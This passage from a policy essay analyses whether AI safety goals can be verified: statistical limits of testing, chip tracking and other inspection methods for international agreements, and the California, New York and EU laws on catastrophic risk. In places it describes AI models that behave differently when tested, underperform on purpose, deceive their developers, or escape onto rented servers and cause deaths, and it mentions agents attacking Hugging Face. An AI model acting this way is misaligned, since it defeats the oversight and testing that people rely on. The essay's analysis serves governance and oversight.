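A thousand clean trials are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3%. To show that a model fails less than once in a million uses, the evaluator needs about three million clean trials. If each trial takes an hour, that is more than 340 years of running time, although many copies can run at once. A single failure among the three million would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 in a million. A system that fails once in a million uses would still fail about ten times a day if people used it ten million times a day.

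The trials also have to resemble real use. Kasirzadeh points out that red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, depends on the testers' skill and imagination, and that the requests a model gets after release may be quite different from theirs. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and running more trials would not fix either problem.

Common harms are much easier to test for. If a regulator wants to know that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1% of conversations with distressed teenagers, about 300 representative conversations with no dangerous advice are enough. A broad goal that covers everyday harms may therefore be easier to test, at least in part, than a narrow goal about mass deaths.

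An evaluator can avoid counting rare failures by testing whether the model is capable of the harm. If a model can't carry out a serious cyberattack even with expert help, the evaluator doesn't need to know how often it would try. One success shows that a model has a capability, but repeated failure is harder to interpret because the evaluator may have given up too early. Two long studies of how countries could verify an AI agreement start with the chips rather than the model's capabilities.

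### Goals that inspectors could check

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the United States and China could each confirm that the other was keeping an agreement. Scher also co-wrote the Off Switch proposal. The paper assumes strong political will on both sides and a very capable cheating government that might spend billions of dollars evading inspectors. Ideally, verification and enforcement would make a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long as it otherwise would.

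They work through three policy goals:

- knowing where the AI chips are;
- knowing that nobody is using those chips for a large training run;
- knowing that the results of model evaluations are authentic.

None of these goals names a harm. Scher and Thiergart say they chose them mainly because earlier research had discussed them and verification seemed feasible, and that other goals may matter more. They would prefer to restrict dangerous development, perhaps by having an international body approve a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they thought the science of AI safety was too immature for that. Their study is good evidence that inspectors could check something useful, but it can't show that the most important goals are checkable, because the goals were chosen partly for being checkable.

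Governments could begin by using inspections to find the chips. Each country would declare its AI data centres and keep a register of its chips. Inspectors would visit, check the identifiers of a random sample, and install cameras so that nobody could remove the chips afterwards. The technology exists, and the main obstacle is persuading governments to admit the inspectors. New chips are easier to track than old ones because fewer than 20 factories make the leading chips, while millions of older ones were already in use without any central record.

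Servers around the world could also locate chips by sending them signals and timing the replies, which each chip would sign with a secret key. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within a millisecond of the signal being sent is at most 150 kilometres from the server. But anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected that chips able to resist tampering by a determined government were at least two years away. Sealing existing chips in tamper-proof boxes with a second, secure processor might be quicker, taking one or two years to develop and another year to produce and fit.

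They advise tracking the chips because a government could hide the data centres that house them. Five thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centres around the world already had more than 10 megawatts of power. A government could split a large training run among 20 such sites. Even if that made the run 30% more expensive, a state that badly wanted to cheat could afford it.

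An inspector who has found a chip still has to learn what it is computing. Reading the code would work today, but it would expose some of a company's or government's most valuable secrets. The operator could instead keep a detailed record of its work, and inspectors could re-run random parts of that work in a data centre that both sides trust. Power meters are less intrusive, but an operator might disguise training as ordinary use by making it 20% slower. Temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could record how much power an approved job draws and watch for changes later.

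Scher and Thiergart are most hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. During training, thousands of chips repeatedly exchange large sets of numbers that determine how to adjust the model. A model that answers users' questions can run on a few dozen or a few hundred chips, with little more than text passing between groups. Inspectors could therefore let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with everything else. Operators could set this up within a year using existing equipment, and nobody would have to reveal code. However, the limit would hinder work with images and video, and new training methods that need less communication could get around it.

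No single method covers every chip, so an operator would combine several in what the authors call compute accounting. The operator would show that the chips had spent so much time on permitted work that too little was left for a violation. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If a forbidden run takes one million chip-hours, the operator has to account for more than 6.2 million of them, or about 86%. But if a government has ten such data centres and can split the run among them, it has to account for more than 71 million out of 72 million, or almost 99%. Chips also often repeat calculations to save memory. A run that nominally takes 10²⁵ operations may really take 1.5 × 10²⁵, and a cheat could try to hide other work in the difference.

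Even if governments could account perfectly for training compute, it would become a worse proxy for a model's capabilities every year. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. At that rate, governments would have to lower the legal size of a training run by about two thirds every year to keep the same capabilities out of reach. A cap on the initial training run also wouldn't cover dangerous capabilities that can come from training an existing model further or running it for longer.

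Authentic evaluations get closer to what governments care about. The developer doesn't want to reveal the model and the evaluator doesn't want to reveal the questions, so they could run the test in a protected part of a chip that accepts only code both have approved. The chip would also compute a short fingerprint of the model, which inspectors could compare with the fingerprint of the model that customers use. This problem is nearly solved in theory, but current hardware may not withstand an attack by a government.

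It is harder to establish whether the test measures the danger. A developer could make a model perform badly on purpose, and Scher and Thiergart think that ruling this out may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems. Safety cases have the same weakness, because a safety case could be wrong even if inspectors confirmed that the developer had trained, tested and monitored the system exactly as promised.

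### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, took up the question of how to combine these methods. Their RAND working paper, which had not been through peer review, draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. It covers activities that need thousands of advanced chips for several months. An inspector has to establish four things about them:

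- the operator's declared work really happened as described;
- the declared work followed the rules;
- nobody used the declared chips for anything else on a large scale;
- nobody has a large hidden stock of chips.

A cheat will look for the weakest of these checks. If inspectors would catch a false record 95% of the time but a hidden stock of chips only 30% of the time, a sensible cheat will hide chips, so the whole regime is only about 30% effective.

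Baker and colleagues therefore propose six "layers", each of which could cover all four points by itself. If three layers worked independently and each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, the chance of at least one catching it would be 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. But if the same corrupt supplier could disable all three, the second and third would add very little.

**Security features inside the chips.** A chip could be designed to start only with approved system software, and that software could produce a signed certificate for every job. This gives the clearest view of what a chip has done. Nvidia and other companies already sell chips with some of the necessary features, and the UK AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot for confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But the features are probably not secure enough for rival governments. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop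 broke a certified Intel security component. If existing chips have flaws that software can't repair, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Network taps are separate devices that could record a random sample of the data passing between chips, which inspectors could compare with the declared work. Both countries could examine the devices in advance. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centres, but the most thorough versions would require new networking hardware. Researchers still need a reliable way to tell from the traffic whether a cluster ran only the job its owner declared.

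Sensors can measure a data centre's power use, heat and other physical signals. If the centre uses much more electricity than its declared work should need, it may be running something else. Inspectors would combine these readings with re-runs of declared jobs on trusted chips. Sensors can be simple, but their readings are imprecise, and a small forbidden job could fit within the margin of error. Researchers also haven't fully worked out how to detect records fabricated to pass a re-run.

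**Whistleblower programmes.** Employees could report violations anonymously, perhaps for a reward, and meet inspectors regularly so that their government could not easily silence them. Governments could set up these programmes soon because they need no new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, any of whom might have disclosed what they knew.

Inspectors could already interview staff and look for inconsistencies. This works even if nobody wants to confess, but a small, well-prepared group might lie successfully. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

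National intelligence agencies can use spies and intercepted communications to detect a violation without the other side's cooperation. The large powers already have these capabilities. Smaller countries would have to trust what the large powers told them, and an accusation based on secret evidence is hard for anyone else to check.

The layers that governments could use soonest thus depend on people, and nobody knows how reliable those layers would be. They may also become less reliable as AI takes over engineering work and fewer people know what a company is doing. The technical layers could be more precise, but they need years of development and deliberate attempts to break them.

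The personnel layers can cover rules that no one has translated into measurements for a sensor to check. An employee can report, for example, that managers ignored a warning or switched off a safeguard. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblowers and interviews could help verify even loosely defined safety commitments. Inspectors could therefore verify a goal about loose systems to some extent, but some of the evidence would be people's judgement, and a hostile government could dispute it.

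### Whether stopping AI is easier than regulating it

Because of difficulties like these, David Krueger argues that stopping AI is easier than regulating it. He means stopping it through an international treaty to dismantle the supply chain for AI chips. He considers this an easier way to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, explicitly setting aside the political difficulty of getting governments to agree.

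He begins with the problem of finding the chips. If factories keep making them, a country can divert a few at a time or build a secret factory. If a shipment disappeared in the United States, China would have to decide whether the Americans had really lost it, and a wrong guess could destroy the agreement or even start a war. Such alarms should be less frequent if nobody is making chips.

Governments that allow some AI would also have to agree on which computations to permit. They could approve existing models and forbid further training, but people can make an existing model more powerful by giving it better tools, or use it to do AI research. They could try to restrict what people ask the model, but a user might split a forbidden task into harmless-looking requests. Governments would have to negotiate repeatedly to keep the list of approved uses up to date.

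Safety standards are another source of disputes. No set of tests can show that an AI system will not go rogue, and developers can design systems to pass particular tests. The United States and China would each have reason to favour tests that suited their own systems, and might also disagree about what "safe" means. The studies of verification give Krueger considerable support here, since the technical methods can't guarantee that evaluations are effective.

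Finally, he argues that a country that leaves an agreement while it still has large data centres may need only months to train a more powerful model, and perhaps days or less to adapt an existing one. If it first has to rebuild the chip industry, other countries would probably have years to negotiate.

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a mathematical model of two rival countries that pause frontier AI. Cooperation can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. If compute keeps growing during the pause, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other country less time to respond. In Gan's calculations, verified and matched safety research extends cooperation to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. The exact months depend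 on the model's assumptions, but the mechanism supports Krueger's view that a pause is weaker if the chip factories stay open.

A complete ban also gives inspectors less to check. With no permitted AI work to declare, they don't have to confirm how developers trained a model or whether it passed a test. They mainly have to look for hidden chips and factories. This is the best verification argument for banning an activity, but it applies much less to milder bans. A cap on training runs, for example, leaves the chips in place, so inspectors still have to find out what the chips are doing.

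Even a strict ban may need complicated rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, combines controls on chips with restrictions on research, because better methods would let a country do more with fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) looks at how governments could check the research restrictions. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and few people can advance the frontier, so inspectors could monitor both the compute and the people. But AI may soon do much of the research itself. The paper also leaves open which research to restrict, so governments would have to settle a dispute much like the one over permitted computations.

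The draft treaty would allow governments to lift the restrictions eventually. Possible conditions include a many-year record of solving problems in making AI systems do what people intend, and an established consensus that the methods work for superintelligence. The parties would therefore still need to agree on safety standards before lifting the restrictions, though a temporary ban gives them more time to do so. They could avoid the need for agreement by making the ban permanent, but they would then lose the technology's benefits.

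A ban would also make hidden chips more valuable. A country that secretly kept 5,000 chips would have little advantage while its rivals had millions, but it might have a large one if those rivals had destroyed theirs. Inspectors would also need a definition of an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart worry that people might one day pool gaming chips for a large training run, in which case a ban on data-centre chips would be too narrow and a wider one would cover chips in people's homes.

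Critics can accept everything Krueger says about enforcement and still reject his policy, because ease of enforcement is only one consideration. Suppose, using invented numbers, that removing the danger is worth 100 points. A ban has an 80% chance of doing so and gives up 40 points of benefits whether it succeeds or not. A testing regime has a 50% chance and gives up 5. The ban is worth 80 − 40 = 40 points and the testing regime 50 − 5 = 45. But if removing the danger is worth 1,000 points, the ban is worth 760 and the testing regime only 495. People who agree about verification may therefore disagree about a ban because they differ on how dangerous AI is.

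The benefits could be large. An essay in the magazine Persuasion argues that the same systems that could design a deadly virus could also help develop vaccines, possibly including one that works against many viruses. It favours government standards and independent expertise to test and approve the more powerful systems. The essay replies to Andrea Miotti's call for a treaty against superintelligence, so it doesn't address Krueger's argument. Even if a testing regime would preserve more benefits, that wouldn't make it easier to enforce. Miotti's ban would give up fewer benefits than Krueger's, because it is aimed at superintelligence, while Krueger's would eliminate the chips that also run ordinary AI.

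Krueger argues that people who prefer tests because stopping AI is too hard still need the power to stop it, since the government would presumably have to stop any system that failed its test. That is true, but stopping one company from releasing one model is a much smaller task than dismantling a worldwide industry, and a government can do it at home without a treaty.

He also claims that only three positions are coherent: substantive international regulation is impossible, stopping and subtler approaches would both work, or only stopping would work. He bets on the last. But someone could reasonably think that governments are much more likely to accept a testing regime than a ban, even though it is harder to enforce, and that a partial reduction in risk is worth having. His list omits this position because he assumes that a policy has to reduce the risk to an acceptable level by itself,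 which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

Krueger's separation of politics from enforcement is awkward too, because many of the same interests affect a government's decision whether to sign a treaty and its later decision whether to break it. He has explained that he imagines being able to choose which policy governments adopt, but not how people behave afterwards. This is a sensible way to compare how well two policies would hold up, but campaigners can't use it to decide which one to work for, since governments might never adopt the policy that would hold up best.

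### Ranking the goals

The table ranks the candidate goals and rules roughly from easiest to hardest to verify. The ranking is a judgement based on what an inspector would have to see, and does not reflect how well each goal or rule would prevent harm.

| Goal or rule | What an inspector would have to see | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes or keeps AI chips | Closed factories and no hidden stocks | Older chips that nobody recorded |
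| No training run above a set size | Where the chips are and what nearly all of them are computing | Runs split among many small sites |
| Every frontier model takes agreed tests | That the tested model is the one in use, and that the tests ran as agreed | A model that passes may still be dangerous |
| Nobody builds superintelligence | Whether a model surpasses people in most fields | Tests may not reveal its full ability |
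| No catastrophic bioweapon or cyberattack made with AI | Whether a model could help an attacker, and whether its safeguards hold | Attackers try things that testers did not |
| No mass deaths from a loose system | How a system behaves without supervision, and whether its operators could stop every copy | Failures may be too rare to find by testing |
| No human extinction from AI | The same, for systems more capable than any that exist | No past case to check the proxies against |

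The activity bans rate well on verifiability and the harm goals rate badly. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the top three rows are already proxies for harm. People object to large numbers of multiplications only because of what they could lead to.

We can test whether ease of verification belongs to the goal by keeping the goal the same and changing the proxy. Scher and Thiergart imagine a future in which an AI system escapes, copies itself to rented servers and causes hundreds of deaths by attacking infrastructure. The American and Chinese governments respond by limiting the size of new training runs. Their aim is close to the goal about loose systems, and inspectors could check the limit by counting chips and accounting for how they were used. If the governments had pursued the same aim by requiring proof that no future system would try to escape, inspectors would have had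 no reliable way to check it.

One verification method can also serve several goals. Governments might want a cap on training for different reasons, as with the Off Switch, but their inspectors would all count the same chips. Baker and colleagues say their methods could serve rules on safety, military limits or sharing AI's benefits, because inspectors mostly need to know which models, data and code somebody used. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification and enforcement measures, covers eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and finds that many measures appear in more than one proposal.

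So how easily a goal can be verified depends mainly on its proxy, though the goal limits which proxies make sense. A government that wants AI's medical benefits can't use the absence of chips as its proxy, however easy that is to inspect. A cap on training is a better proxy for slowing a race than for preventing a loose system, because somebody might create one by modifying a small model. Baker and colleagues warn that complying with a limit on operations or on a test score doesn't show that the limit achieves its purpose. They also think no fixed amount of compute or level of capability can stay out of reach forever, so they see verification as a way to gain time to build defences.

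Adding a second harm to an agreement may therefore be easier than it seems. Once inspectors can identify a model and test it securely, they can use the same equipment to test whether it helps with bioweapons as well as whether it tries to escape. The addition would still require designing another test and negotiating its standard. This could take little extra work if both governments already accept the test, but otherwise it could delay the whole agreement, as Krueger fears.

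Supporters of the goal about loose systems could also look for a proxy that tracks whether a system is loose more closely than the size of a training run does. Operators can't stop a system promptly unless they know where every copy is. Inspectors could check whether a developer keeps the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, inside a few monitored data centres, and could time a practice shutdown. A failed drill would reveal a serious problem before anyone died, though a successful one wouldn't prove that the operators could stop a system that resisted. This proxy doesn't work for models that anyone can download, because nobody can know where all the copies are. For other models, Scher and Thiergart estimated that it would take between one and five years of work to keep the weights inside their data centres securely enough to satisfy a rival government.

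## The harms that AI laws and bills name

Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have already written some of these goals into law. California and New York aim to prevent catastrophes, which they define the same way. The EU's AI Act covers many more kinds of harm and doesn't set a minimum number of deaths for any of them.

### How the laws define a catastrophe

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have made developers guard against "critical harm". According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, the term covered:

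- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms of similar severity.

The bill's item on unsupervised crimes comes closest to the goal about loose systems, though it would also have covered a model whose owner could have stopped it and didn't. The bill didn't define "mass casualties", so a court might have had to decide whether 20 deaths were enough.

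Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a risk is catastrophic if a frontier model could foreseeably help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

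Summaries of the law sometimes state this definition imprecisely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists evading control as a catastrophic risk in its own right, but under the statute it qualifies only if the deaths, injuries or damage could also pass the threshold.

California's definition refers to evading the control of a "developer or user", so it may cover cases that the goal about loose systems leaves out. For example, a model that a user has talked out of its safeguards is arguably evading its developer's control. The definition also has some large exclusions. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that it omits lawful federal government activity, which presumably includes most military uses.

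The words "single incident" also exclude harm spread across separate events. If a model contributed to 20 accidents that each killed 40 people, none would reach the threshold, even though 800 people would be dead. SB 1047 would at least have counted a series of cyberattacks together. Neither text covers the slow decay of institutions.

New York adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk through negotiation. When the legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the bill covered disasters that killed more than 100 people or did more than $1 billion of damage, according to Salib's *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (2025). In December, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) still listed the 100-death threshold as a difference from California. Amendments have since removed that difference, and according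 to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states now share one definition.

Illinois passed SB 315 in early 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation that his company supported.

The EU AI Act bans some practices, such as social scoring, and regulates "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and policing. It has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. California's list has close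 equivalents of the first three but not of manipulation, which could ruin an election without causing any deaths.

| Law or bill | Harms named | Harm threshold | Who is covered | Main instruments | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, unsupervised crimes by a model, comparable harms | "Mass casualties", or $500 million for some harms | Developers of models that take over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, and of some fine-tuned versions | Safety plan, shutdown capability, yearly outside audit, ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Vetoed in September 2024 |
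| California SB 53 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or crimes without oversight, evading control | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion, in one incident | Developers of models over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | Law since September 2025 |
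| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Published framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours, new oversight office | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Banned practices, harm to health, safety and rights from high-risk uses, systemic risks from the largest models | None | Providers and users of many kinds of AI, with systemic-risk duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Bans, checks before sale, risk assessments, incident reports, fines | In force since 2024 and applied in stages, with high-risk duties delayed |

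Causing a catastrophe is not itself a violation of California's SB 53, so the law's threshold of 50 deaths has limited effect. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement, does not report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. A developer that followed its framework and reported promptly would have complied with SB 53 even if its model had killed a thousand people, although the victims could still sue under other laws. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum fine per violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

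SB 53 requires developers to report events much smaller than catastrophes, including a loss of control that injures one person. They must also report when a model deceives them in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke deception. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary of these reports, which could eventually show whether small incidents help predict large ones.

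When the Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions of terms such as "frontier developer", it must consider whether outsiders could verify that a company fits the definition. The law gives it no similar task for the definition of catastrophic risk, where outside checking would be much harder.

### Why one bill failed and similar ones passed

Most legislators supported SB 1047, so its failure is not a clear counterexample to the claim that people easily agree on preventing catastrophes. The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 and the Senate 30–9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* on the same wiki records a vote of 29–8 for SB 53 a year later.

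In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's author that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model. It would hold a large model to strict standards even for basic tasks, whether or not anyone was using it for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He didn't argue that the state should leave catastrophic risk alone or that the bill named the wrong harms.

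Newsom's message contains some evidence for narrow laws. In the previous 30 days, he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks, while the one bill about future catastrophes failed. This suggests separate laws for separate harms can pass quickly when people can already see the harm, but it is weaker evidence about harms that haven't happened yet.

The reasons in the message were probably not Newsom's only reasons, because SB 53 has the same weakness he objected to. It still uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so it misses small, dangerous models. In the law's findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may eventually need further legislation.

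The requirements for developers changed much more. SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year, hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and be able to shut their models down. SB 53 contains none of those requirements and relies mainly on publication and reporting.

Industry pressure probably mattered too. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, arguing that it regulated how companies developed models instead of the harm people did with them. Legislators had already softened the bill by then. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, one amendment let the state sue only once harm had happened or was imminent.

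After the veto, Newsom ordered an expert report. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* says the report called for transparency and whistleblower protection, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes SB 53 as an attempt to put the report's recommendations into law. SB 53's supporters included a large trade union, a state oversight commission and groups that fear rogue AI. Their support is a fair example of the kind of agreement Sunstein described, since they don't need to share a view of superintelligence to want companies to publish their safety plans.

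The drafts of SB 53 also suggest that the main dispute was over the threshold, audits and penalties. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed an earlier version that set the threshold at 100 people and required outside audits from 2030, once there were enough auditors. The final law sets the threshold at 50 people and does not require audits. The committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025) also records a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

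Much the same thing happened in New York. The original RAISE Act required "appropriate" safeguards against disasters and allowed penalties of $10 million to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul would sign the bill only if it was amended, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models*. The amendments removed the outside audits and whistleblower rules and lowered the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry.

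In both states, the harm threshold became stricter while the measures became weaker, which suggests that the number of deaths was not the main obstacle. Lowering the threshold from 100 deaths to 50 makes little difference to a company that only has to write about a risk, but it matters far more to one that might have to hold back a model.

Salib notes that Kevin Frazier, Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein opposed RAISE, SB 1047 or both, even though all three accept that AI could cause large disasters and that some targeted regulation would be reasonable. They complained, for example, that terms such as "unreasonable" were vague and that attorneys general lacked resources. Salib replies that such complaints would apply to almost any law, and that rejecting a decent bill makes sense only if a better one is likely to follow.

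He was right that states could avoid conflicting rules by copying one another, since New York later copied California's definition. But the critics in his examples already shared the goal and still opposed the bills, which suggests that agreeing on policy takes much more than a shared goal.

The EU did pass a broad law, but it later delayed duties that mostly concern everyday uses. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved some high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and others from August 2027 to August 2, 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months. The European Commission had argued that companies needed technical standards that weren't ready.

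The same amending law added bans, effective December 2026, on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The duties for general-purpose models had already taken effect in August 2025. So legislators can postpone one section of a broad law and add another without delaying the rest, at least once the law has passed.

These cases show that laws about catastrophes and laws about many harms can both pass, and that agreement on preventing catastrophes doesn't guarantee a governor's signature. They can't show which kind of goal is easier to agree on. Europe's record is one success in one attempt, which is compatible at 95% confidence with a true success rate as low as 5%.

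The American laws aren't independent attempts either, because New York borrowed from California and many of the same companies lobbied in both states. The bills also differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of their goals. Between SB 1047 and SB 53, the policy instruments changed, Newsom received his report, and the technology advanced by a year.

The choice of cases also skews the comparison. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* points out that most state AI laws and proposals are about bias, discrimination or deception of consumers. A fair comparison should include the proposals that failed. The laws on catastrophic harm also burden very few companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight. That may have made it easier to pass than a law covering every employer or hospital, regardless of the harm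 each named.

### Amodei's June and September essays

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that transparency was no longer enough. He had supported it earlier because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless work while missing the real dangers. He thought the newest models, especially Claude Mythos Preview with its hacking ability, had changed that.

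He wants to require qualified outsiders to test frontier models, much as aircraft must be certified. The tests would cover the four risks in Anthropic's framework, including automated research. The government could use the proposal's strongest measure, blocking a model, only because of one of those four risks.

Amodei wants that limit to protect against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, a reason that has little to do with agreement or verification. A government that could block a model over any harm might block one because the president disliked its answers. A short list of harms makes that abuse easier to recognise, although an official could still exaggerate one of the four risks.

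He proposes different measures for other harms. For lost jobs, he suggests measures such as wage insurance and tax incentives to keep workers, with long-term income support if the losses are permanent. For the abuse of state power, he suggests accountability rules for autonomous weapons. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's summary of its framework, would leave child safety and consumer protection to the states. The whole agenda covers many harms, but an official couldn't block a model to protect jobs.

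Naming the harms is only a small part of writing such a law. OpenAI published its own framework eight days before Anthropic's, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised OpenAI's for being much more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure risk, where to set thresholds and who would do the assessing. Two companies could endorse the same four harms and still leave those decisions to others.

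By September, Amodei wanted the industry to slow down as well. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. "Pacing" means improving capabilities slowly enough for safety work to keep up, without halting training. Amodei proposes that companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies and governments in democracies coordinate on standards and speed limits, and that democracies then seek wider international coordination.

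An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a company. Banking supervisors already work this way in some large banks. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished product. Amodei calls this the key to verifying any promise about pacing. Embedded evaluators would address some weaknesses of testing, because they might learn that a team had trained a model to pass a particular test.

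The September plan covers several harms: Amodei mentions loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. It also has several instruments, though embedded evaluators could equally serve a policy aimed at a single harm.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI's Sam Altman matched the commitment to embedded evaluators, and that Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the proposal. President Trump rejected a slowdown. In *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, which makes it hard to say whether anyone is moving it too fast. He, Schneider and Sun also worried about how much the plan relied on METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and is one of very few trusted assessors, and they doubted that any of the plan would last without legislation.

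The main result that autumn was a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board. A company could use these measures against almost any harm. No court can enforce the accord, so a company that ignored it might be embarrassed but would not be fined.

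### The November essay and its critics

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turns the earlier ideas into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

The government's power would be broader than in June. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that authorities could stop a company from training a dangerous model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it. This would cover models still being tested, like those that attacked Hugging Face. The list of risks also changed. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the compulsory tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, while automated research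 would have a separate rule.

Under that rule, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next generation, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. This would give people time to study the new model before the company used it to build a stronger one.

The more a new model speeds up development, the more the wait would slow it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company needs 120 days to develop its next model with the help of an old one, and using a new one would double the speed of the work. Without a wait, development would take 60 days. With a 60-day wait, the company would do half the work at the old speed and the other half in 30 days, so development would take 90 days, or 50% longer. If the new model made the work ten times as fast, development would take 12 days without the wait and 66 days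 with it, which is more than five times as long.

The speed limit therefore slows companies most when AI is improving itself fastest, which is when people have the least time to notice a problem. Compliance with the limit is also easier to check than a harm, because embedded evaluators could look at which models the research staff were using and when. They would still have to judge whether a new model was "much more capable" than the last one, and whether a project that a company called safety research was really improving capabilities.

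Pacing itself would be harder to apply. Amodei has a good reason to prefer capability thresholds to a cap on compute, because compute becomes a worse proxy for capability every year. Authorities could then block a model that passed a threshold without matching safeguards. But his essay leaves the threshold values to an expert agency. Governments would have to negotiate over test scores, with the disputes that Krueger expects.

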